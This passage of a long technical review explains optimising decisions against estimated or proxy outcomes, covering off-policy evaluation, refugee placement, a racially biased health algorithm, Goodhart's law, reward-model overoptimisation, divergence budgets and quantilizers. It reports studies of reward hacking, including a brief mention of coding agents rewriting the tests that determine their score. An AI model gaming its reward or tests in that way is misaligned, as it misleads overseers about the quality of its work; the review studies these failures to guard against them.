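A mean squared error of 0.0325 is less impressive than it sounds, because the benefits in the records have a variance of only 1/12, or 0.083. The line therefore leaves 39% of the variation unexplained. The example becomes more convincing as the peak moves closer to 1. With a peak at 0.99, the line leaves only 4% unexplained, predicts a benefit of 0.995 at dose 1, and is just as wrong there. Bastani and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated, but it is calibrated only on average. With the peak at 0.9, the average prediction for the top tenth of doses is 0.90 and the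 average benefit is 0.50. A reliability diagram would show this difference. Such errors are harder to find when a model uses dozens of patient characteristics, because cases with the same prediction can have very different errors.

In the other example, the model has the correct form. Refugees can go to town A or town B, and nearly everyone in the records went to B. Their success depends on a personal characteristic, say education, and the choice of town makes no difference. Because so few people went to A, it is hard to tell from the records whether education helps everywhere or only in B.

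The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The penalty is smallest if the model attributes half the effect to education in general and half to education in town B. Predictions for B are then correct, but the model underestimates the effect of education in A by half. It therefore wrongly predicts that poorly educated refugees would do better in A than in B. A model trained on a separate sample would divide the effect in the same way and make the same error.

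If the share of people in A were fixed, this error would disappear as the number of records grew and the analyst relaxed the penalty. In the proof, that share shrinks as the number of records grows, while the penalty stays large enough to make the two explanations hard to tell apart. The result is a reason for caution about rare actions, such as treating group B in the clinic, not about regularised models in general.

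The doubly robust estimate would correct both examples if the analyst knew the historical probabilities and used records that were not used to choose the rule. When actions are rare, however, the estimate may vary too much to be useful. Bastani and colleagues consider the problem most serious for medium-sized data sets, which are large enough to train a model that passes the usual checks but too small for weighting to reveal the model's errors.

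A survey of the journal *Management Science* looked for papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision, and reported an improvement. Of the 55 papers found, 53 used a model to evaluate the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model for both optimisation and evaluation. Only four used a separate evaluation model trained on held-out data, and none of the nine that reported confidence intervals adjusted them for the optimisation. Researchers in this journal therefore rarely use a method that could reveal that a predicted improvement is false, though the survey did not measure how many of the reported improvements are false.

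### The dispute over refugee placement

Bastani and colleagues also tested the problem in a simulation of refugee placement in the United States. It was based on a 2018 study that proposed assigning refugees to the locations where an algorithm predicted they were most likely to find work. The simulated refugees had realistic characteristics and were assigned among 43 locations with limited places. Both the refugee and the location affected the chance of employment, but no location suited some refugees better than others, so reassigning people could not change the expected employment rate.

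The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 others to locations. The 2018 study's method, which fits a separate set of decision trees for each location, predicted a gain in employment of around 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains. Retraining on resampled data reduced the false gain for some models but not for others, and the ranking of the models changed when the researchers altered the simulation. The weighting estimate was unbiased but varied too much between runs to show whether there was a gain.

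Bansak and colleagues, several of whom wrote the 2018 study, replied with the real-data estimates given earlier, which kept the original predictions and assignments. The estimated gain was 13.2 percentage points by the model-based method, 9.6 by the doubly robust method (interval −4.5 to 23.6) and 14.2 by weighting (with a similarly wide interval). They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results.

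These intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. By the doubly robust estimate, the model could have overstated the gain by as much as 17.7 points, more than the entire gain, or understated it by as much as 10.4. The results are evidence against an error as large as the one in the simulation, which would be about 20 points at the actual employment rate of 34%.

The evidence that placement helps at all is stronger. When Bansak and colleagues combined the smallest locations into one, which reduces the variance, the estimated gain was 14.6 points with the doubly robust method (interval 1.4 to 27.7) and 17.7 points with weighting (interval 4.2 to 31.1). The methods all use the same refugees, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. On newer data with a different type of model, the estimated gain was 8.4 points with the model-based method, 8.5 with the doubly robust method,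 and 4.3 with weighting (interval −7.0 to 15.7).

Bansak and colleagues suggest that the true gain may exceed the predicted one, because a model will understate the differences between locations if regularisation pulls its predictions towards the average. This is plausible, but the example of the two towns shows that regularisation can also create differences that don't exist. This could also happen with a separate model for each location, since the penalty may shrink the effect of education in a small location, where there is little data, while leaving it intact in a large one.

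The simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report a large gain where there is none, and that familiar checks on a model don't rule this out. It can't show that this happened in the 2018 study, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. Based on the reply, a real gain is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

### Correcting the estimate

The simplest correction for chance is to choose the rule on one set of records and evaluate it on another, but this leaves fewer records for the choice. Suppose two rules differ in risk by two standard errors, calculated from all the data. Choosing with half the data doubles the average regret, from 0.16 to 0.32 of those standard errors.

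Cross-fitting reduces the waste by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. But the halves may select different rules, so the average may not describe the rule that the decision-maker adopts. Li compared two versions of the method for rules that treat a fixed share of cases. Cross-fitting only the outcome model, while choosing the rule from all the records, made the optimistic bias worse. Choosing the rule on separate records as well reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated settings, seven of which used the same patients' characteristics. But this version estimated how well the selection procedure performs when it uses only part of the data, not the risk of the rule chosen from all of it.

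Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey published a method in 2024 that uses all the data both to choose a rule and to estimate its risk. It relies on the chosen rule's estimate being lower than the runner-up's. Suppose two rules have independent risk estimates of 6% and 8%, each with a standard error of two points. The first rule would not have been chosen if its estimate had been above 8%, so the method considers only estimates below that. It then finds the true risk at which such an estimate would be equally likely to fall above or below 6%. This gives 6.6%, a modest correction.

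When the two lowest estimates are close, the correction can become absurdly large. If the runner-up's estimate were 6.1%, the same calculation would give a true risk of about 34%. Andrews and colleagues therefore also propose a hybrid that keeps the answer within a range likely to contain the true values of all the candidates. In this example, that would limit the estimate to about 12% at most. Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid's intervals tended to be wider than necessary, but missed the true value too often in small samples with yes-or-no outcomes.

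Neither approach helps a decision-maker find a better rule. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes choosing a rule based partly on how convincingly a later test could confirm its benefit. The measure is the expected z-score, which is the predicted gain over the historical rule divided by the standard error that the weighting estimate would have on the test data.

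The clinic could apply this to its own mistaken predictions by testing them on another 1,000 patients treated under the historical rule. The historical rule has a predicted risk of 9.1%.

| Rule | Predicted gain (percentage points) | Expected z-score | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat B only | 3.1 | 1.5 | 10% |
| Treat none | 1.1 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Treat a random quarter of B | 1.6 | 1.9 | 8.5% |

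"B only" has almost three times the predicted gain of "treat none" but would be no easier to confirm, because a test would depend on about ten heavily weighted patients. Treating a random quarter of group B and nobody in group A has the highest expected z-score of any rule. This illustrates the paper's general result that the rule that is easiest to confirm moves part of the way from the historical rule towards the predicted best actions, and moves least where the outcomes are noisy or the predicted benefit is small. Any rule with a larger predicted gain has a lower expected z-score.

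This choice would have cut the clinic's regret from 2 points to 0.5, but the rule would probably have failed its test, because its expected z-score at the true probabilities is only 0.8. Like pessimistic selection, the method also favours rules close to existing practice, so it can miss a large improvement that can't be confirmed from the records. Bastani and colleagues point out that an analyst can calculate the highest attainable z-score in advance. If it is too low, no rule is likely to pass the test.

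### When correction makes the decision worse

A better estimate of the winner's risk does not always lead to a better choice. Berman and colleagues compared nine families of corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. No method was best for every purpose. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. When they differed by 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was best by every measure.

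Choosing without a correction gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. Corrections that resample the data change only the reported estimate, so they don't affect regret. Sample splitting increases regret, for the reason given above. These experiments divided participants equally between treatments, so the estimates were about equally precise. The experiments therefore don't show that uncorrected selection is best in cases like the clinic's, where the estimates are based on very different numbers of patients.

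Correcting for bias can also lead an organisation to keep a more harmful practice. The correction usually increases the variance of an estimate, so an organisation that requires strong evidence before changing its practice may be unable to tell whether the new one is better. A hospital in this position could decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be, use all its data to choose a rule, and report a corrected estimate with its uncertainty.

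### Calibration after selection

Selection can also undo calibration. A verifier is a model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers written by another model. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, tested verifiers, including one built by their own company. When that verifier gave individual answers a confidence of 80% to 90%, 92% of them were correct. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, only 78% of the picks in the same confidence range were correct. In all 126 runs, across different combinations of models, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidate answers.

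This is partly because the search favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. The candidates also all answer the same question, so its difficulty affects them all. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 40% correct. The verifier gives a high score to 80% of answers to easy questions and 40% of answers to hard ones. Of all high-scoring answers, 73% are correct, so a stated confidence of 73% is calibrated. But among ten answers to the same question, at least one will almost always have a high score, even if the question is hard. If the verifier picks a high-scoring answer to each question, only about 65% of its picks are correct.

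Calibrating the verifier on individual answers does not solve this. Its confidence in answers picked from 16 candidates was still too high in 111 of 113 combinations of answering model and verifier. Zhuang and colleagues also set confidence thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. The error rate exceeded that limit in 44 of 67 combinations when the thresholds were based on individual answers, and in none when they were based on selected answers.

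The remedy is to calibrate on the output of the whole selection procedure. Zhuang and colleagues ran the procedure on questions with known answers and adjusted the confidence of each pick using the number of competitors and their average score. Across 184 settings, including some with procedures that pass uncertain cases to another model, this reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from 20.5 percentage points to 2.7. On data sets not used for calibration, picks were still overconfident by up to 6.1 points.

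## Optimising against a proxy for harm

The corrections so far assume that the recorded outcome is the harm the decision-maker wants to prevent. Often it is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that harm. Suppose a hospital learns of complications only when it sees the patient again. If it discharges patients without a follow-up visit, 12% have complications, but only half of those return to report them. If it schedules a follow-up visit, 8% have complications, and doctors find them all. The recorded rates are 6% without follow-up and 8% with it, so plug-in selection favours no follow-up, with a regret of four percentage points. More records would make the 6% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

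### When the records measure the wrong outcome

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

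The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Costs understated the needs of Black patients, whose care cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to discrimination and distrust within health care. A check of calibration within each racial group would have found little wrong, because it would have used costs too.

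The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the outcome to predict.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

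All three models do reasonably well at finding both expensive and sick patients, but the share of Black patients selected nearly doubles between the first and the last. An analyst who compared only the models' accuracy might have considered the choice unimportant.

The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the predicted outcome could achieve in practice.

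Human review corrected little of the error. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new outcome is still a proxy, since doctors can only record illnesses in patients they see. Also, the programme is meant to help people, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems only assume that the neediest patients benefit most.

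### How selection widens the gap

A proxy's errors matter more when the search for a good score covers more options. Most of the literature uses scores for which higher is better, such as a predicted risk with its sign reversed. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true value is then the score multiplied by var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)), the shrinkage factor from the previous section. If both variances are 1, the expected true value is half the score. The best-scoring of 100 options has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8, while the best-scoring of 1,000 averages 4.6 and 2.3. Searching more options therefore increases the overestimate but still finds a better option on average.

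This can change if large errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the selected options eventually falls back to the average for all options as the score required for selection rises.

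The table shows this for true values drawn from a standard normal distribution. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the probability of an error above x is about 1/(2x²) for large x.

| Options selected | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Score above 2 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
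| Score above 3 | 1.75 | 0.68 |
| Score above 10 | 5.10 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, about one option in 200 scores above 10, almost always because an ordinary option has a huge error. With normal errors, fewer than one in a trillion scores that high. A records system that loses the outcomes of transferred patients could produce heavy-tailed errors by making a dangerous rule appear almost harmless.

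In this example, making the threshold stricter beyond a score of about 2 makes the selected options worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a strong Goodhart's law. The paper finds this effect when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, whereas normal errors produce only a weak effect.

### Four ways a proxy fails

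The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the normal example above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
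- *Extremal*: selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limit, so the relationship between readings and damage changes in the worst storms.
- *Causal*: acting on the situation changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but many windmills in one area can slow the wind.
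- *Adversarial*: other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The mechanisms need different responses. Shrinkage can correct the estimate for regressional error, although no imperfect measure avoids it entirely. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because there may be no sign of it in ordinary cases. Addressing causal failure requires data on what happens when someone intervenes, such as data from the clinic's randomised treatments. Adversarial failure depends on incentives, for instance whether a hospital loses money for each complication it reports.

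Medical cost, the proxy in Obermeyer's study, depends on access to care as well as on illness. Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype of proxy failure an ignored additional cause, and they treat it as a worse form of regressional error if the extra cause behaves like random noise. In the study, access to care differed systematically by race, so shrinking all the predictions uniformly would not have helped.

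### Experiments with learned reward models

Researchers can use language models to measure how a proxy fails as optimisation against it increases. A *reward model* is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it scores an answer by how much people would like it. Developers then train a language model to give answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

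Researchers usually measure the optimisation pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new model and the original:

KL(new ‖ original) = Σ P_new(x) log( P_new(x) / P_original(x) ).

This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. It is zero if the two models behave identically. All logarithms here are natural.

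The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*: generate n answers with the original model and keep the one with the highest score. If u is the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer, best-of-n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average of log u among the chosen answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.6. Even n = 60,000 only brings it to 10.

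In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters because human labels were too expensive. They used its comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check proxy reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

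The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain is largest when picking from about 1,400 answers, at a divergence of 6.25. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers. It is therefore hard to go far past the peak with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model because each step builds on the last, although it needs more divergence to reach the same score.

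The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula fit the later results well, which is stronger evidence for it than if they had chosen it after seeing them. Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same proxy brought a smaller improvement, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

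Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they imply that true value rises steadily with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy might still give higher scores to longer answers when they are already far too long.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied language models trained directly on preferences, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

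Gao's experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so the results leave out any difference between what human labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of manipulation in systems that write code and use tools, such as rewriting the tests that determine their score.

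### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons, a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one question, and the divergence is at most K, then

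average gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit based on K holds however good the data are. For best-of-100, K = 3.6, so the gain is at most 2.69σ. Choosing the truly best of 100 answers would gain 2.51σ. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Nothing is known about the rest, and the best of m answers is only about σ√(2 log m) above average.

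Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow roughly as log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks optimising errors. This rule is hard to apply directly because p is a crude stand-in for how well a proxy generalises from one question to another, and nobody knows its value. If M is 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 when p is 1 and 8.0 when p is 0.01.

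Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 questions. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They tested the proxies on 128 other questions, with 8,192 answers per question, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, but √(log M) was significantly better for the two larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. On either curve, more data therefore helps very little. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

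These experiments mainly test the data part of the formula. The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls, because it puts a limit on the best attainable gain, not on the damage from optimising the proxy too far. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a language model trained against the proxy.

### Divergence budgets

Developers commonly keep a new model close to one whose behaviour they know by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the reward, or by stopping training when the divergence reaches a limit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping would have, because the score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

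A divergence budget gives weak protection against rare harms because it limits an average. If the original model causes harm in 0.1% of cases, a new model with a budget of 3.6 could cause harm in 62%. Best-of-100 has the same divergence, but it can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely, so its rate of harm is below 10%. A decision-maker who cares about rare harms should consider both the size of the divergence and the method that produced it.

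When scores are heavy-tailed, even a tiny budget may be too large. Suppose the original model produces a score above x with probability 1/(2x²). A new model can behave as before except that it produces such scores with probability 1/x, which raises the average score by at least about 1.

| x | Share of cases with a score above x | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.007 |
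| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 |

If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 0.5. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true values are not heavy-tailed, their average hardly changes despite the high average score, because the new model behaves differently in so few cases.

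This result holds even if errors depend on true values, but it proves only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty probably would not find them. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. For light-tailed errors, they reach the reassuring result that true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. That result assumes errors are independent of true values, which they doubt is the case in practice.

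Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The scores mostly appeared close to normally distributed, though one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for text with an extremely high score. If 1% of outputs had been the best text they found, the average score would have risen by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13, so this shortcut required far too much divergence to be a threat. A search by one method on one model can't rule out shortcuts that require less.

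The later work by Aouad and colleagues provides only indirect evidence. The peak gain grew with the amount of data in the same way under best-of-n and under a reweighting of answers that approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. But they fitted the formula only to each proxy's peak, and 8,192 answers per question are too few to reveal errors that occur once in a million answers.

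A bounded score prevents this unlimited form of the failure. A predicted probability of harm, for example, can't fall below zero, so no single case can make a rule look infinitely safe. But a bounded score can still fail in other ways, as it did at the hospital that abandoned its follow-up visits.

### Ensembles and trusted measurements

An *ensemble* of reward models averages several proxies or uses the lowest of their scores. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between proxies. Five models trained to predict medical cost would all repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found, so averaging them wouldn't remove it. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, and each proxy has an error variance of 1, half of it shared with the others. With five proxies, the error variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, so the share of a high score that reflects true value rises from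 50% to 1/1.6, or 62.5%. Adding more proxies can't raise it above 67%.

Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, is pessimistic selection and has the same weakness when the models agree on a wrong answer. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of one of these papers that ensembles mitigate the problem but do not eliminate it.

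Early stopping relies on a measure that the decision-maker trusts more than the proxy, such as a specialist's examination of a small sample of patients. Someone applies this measure at intervals and stops the search when its results get worse. The timing need not be exact. On Gao's best-of-n curve, stopping at a value of d 30% above or below the peak loses only 9% of the gain.

When harm is rare, checking a rule against the trusted measure takes many cases. Reliably detecting a rise in harm from 1% to 2% requires examining about 2,300 cases for each version of the rule. If the decision-maker compares many versions on the same cases, the trusted measure also becomes a target of optimisation.

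Trusted labels can also improve the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k equal parts, and training a new proxy on fresh labels before each, would add βd log k to the final gold score, or about 1.4βd for four parts. They assume, but did not test, that α and β stay the same each time. Retraining the proxy this way would not reduce the regressional error reflected in α.

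### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) limits the damage without assuming anything about the proxy's errors. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the treatment plans that experienced doctors would write. It then chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of that distribution, rather than taking the plan with the best score.

Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces the others to zero, so Q(a) is never more than B(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that can't be negative,

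Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (B(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under B.

If an action drawn from the trusted distribution causes harm with probability 0.001 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer causes harm with probability at most 0.01, even if the proxy gives its highest scores to the most harmful actions. No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the trusted distribution. The concentrability coefficient similarly limits how much more likely an action can be than in the logged data.

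Best-of-10 has the same limit, since it makes no action more than ten times as likely, but it gives a lower average score. With normally distributed scores, a random choice from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. The best of 100 averages 2.51, so the tighter limit lowers the score, which also means a worse result if the proxy is good.

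The guarantee is only useful if the trusted distribution is already very safe. In the clinic, even the best rule harms 8% of patients, so a factor of ten would allow harm to 80%. Quantilizers are better suited to preventing rare disasters than to reducing common harms.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If someone chooses from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. This matters when actions that are harmless individually cause harm in combination. Choosing once from the top tenth of complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten, but requires a trusted source of whole plans and a way to score them before anyone carries them out.

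## Testing the chosen rule on fresh data

A clinic can test its chosen rule by following it for new patients and counting the harms. The clinic must not have used these patients' records to choose the rule, because a rule tends to look safer than it is on the records used to choose it.

Suppose the clinic follows one fixed rule for n independent patients, and a share R̂ of them come to harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk R satisfies

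R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. If 8% of patients came to harm, the clinic could state with 95% confidence that the rule's true risk is at most 11.9%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any outcome between 0 and 1, so its bound is loose for rare harms, which vary less from sample to sample. For a yes-or-no harm, the exact binomial bound is tighter. With 80 harms among 1,000 patients, the binomial bound is about 9.6%. With no harms, it is 0.3%, compared with 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality.

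### A staged trial of "B only"

If the clinic followed "B only" for 1,000 new patients, it would leave about 800 patients in group A untreated and treat about 200 in group B. At the true probabilities, about 40 patients in group A and 60 in group B would come to harm, or 10% overall. Hoeffding's inequality would also give a lower limit of 6.1% on the risk. That is just high enough to rule out the clinic's prediction of 6%, but not high enough to show that "B only" is worse than "treat none", which has a risk of 8%.

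The 200 treated patients alone would be enough to show that treatment raises the rate of harm in their group. Their rate would be about 30%, with a margin of 8.7 percentage points, so the lower limit would be 21.3%, above the 20% for untreated patients in the same group. Both rules leave group A untreated, so including its patients only adds noise to the comparison.

The clinic could learn this without treating all 200 patients. Suppose it decides in advance to adopt the treatment only if the exact 95% upper bound on the harm rate is below 20%, which allows at most 30 harmed patients out of 200. It treats 50 patients first and stops if 13 or more are harmed. Otherwise it continues until it has treated all 200 or a 31st patient is harmed, at which point the treatment can no longer pass.

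At the true probability of 0.30, the first check would end the trial 78% of the time, and the treatment would have almost no chance of passing. If the clinic's prediction of 0.10 had been right, the treatment would have passed about 99% of the time. A treatment that lowered the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.15 would pass only slightly more than half the time, so a failed trial does not show that a treatment is harmful.

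Stopping early because of harm can't increase the chance of approving a bad treatment, but approving early can. If the clinic could also adopt the treatment after 50 patients, a bad treatment would have two chances to pass, and the clinic would have to divide the 5% error probability between the two tests.

The plan also treats the 20% figure for untreated patients as known, although it comes from 190 old records. A more careful trial would randomly assign some of the new patients to no treatment. This would require more patients, but a change in the clinic's population would then affect both groups alike.

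### Testing several candidates

If a clinic tested 20 unsafe rules independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and 1,000 observations of each, the Hoeffding margin rises from 0.039 to √(ln(400)/2,000) = 0.055. The margin grows fairly slowly with the number of candidates because that number enters the formula only through the square root of a logarithm.

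*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general method. The user sets a risk limit α, and for each candidate the method tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. For a yes-or-no harm event, the p-value can be the probability of seeing no more harms than were observed if the risk were exactly α. The method certifies every candidate whose p-value is at most δ divided by the number of candidates.

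With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified candidates are within the limit, so the user can choose among them on other grounds, such as cost, even using the same data. If no candidate passes, the method returns none.

With a limit of 10% and 1,000 observations, a single candidate passes if it has at most 84 harms, but when 20 candidates are tested, each must have 73 or fewer. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this stricter standard. The user ranks the candidates before seeing the test data, for instance from most to least cautious, and tests them in that order until one fails. Each may then have up to 84 harms, but if an early candidate fails by chance, the later ones are never tested.

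Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the method to prediction tasks such as labelling images, where anyone who knows the correct answer can score every candidate rule. Treatment rules are harder to test because we can observe each patient's outcome under only one treatment.

In *When Should a World Model Move?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit lost to such caution. For each group of cases, their method adopts a model's forecast only if a Hoeffding bound shows an improvement, and otherwise keeps the current value. In a constructed example with 200 test cases per group, accepting every group that showed an average improvement gave a 6.96% chance of accepting at least one harmful group. Requiring the bound reduced that chance to 0.00010%, but it also reduced the acceptance rate for beneficial groups from 98.2% to 66.6%. An error rate of one in a million is far stricter than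 most users would ask for, which suggests that a less conservative bound could have kept more of the benefit.

A cautious method can still reduce average loss. On 28,684 monthly data series, the method used the model's forecast for only 14% and had an average loss of 0.588, compared with 0.599 for always keeping the current value and 0.621 for always using the forecast.

### Certifying a rule without following it

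Sometimes a new rule must pass a test before anyone may use it. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) proposed a confidence bound on a rule's performance that uses only records collected under other rules. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gives an algorithm that uses such bounds to choose a rule. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a rule that performs below the minimum with probability at most δ.

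Large weights make this difficult. In the weighting estimate for "B only", each harmed patient in group B counts twenty times, so the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 fresh records under the historical rule is 20 × 0.039, or about 77 percentage points. A margin based on the standard error would be about six points, but it relies on a normal approximation that is poor when ten patients dominate the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls algorithms "safe" if they use exact bounds and only "semi-safe" if they use a t-test or the bootstrap, which resamples the data.

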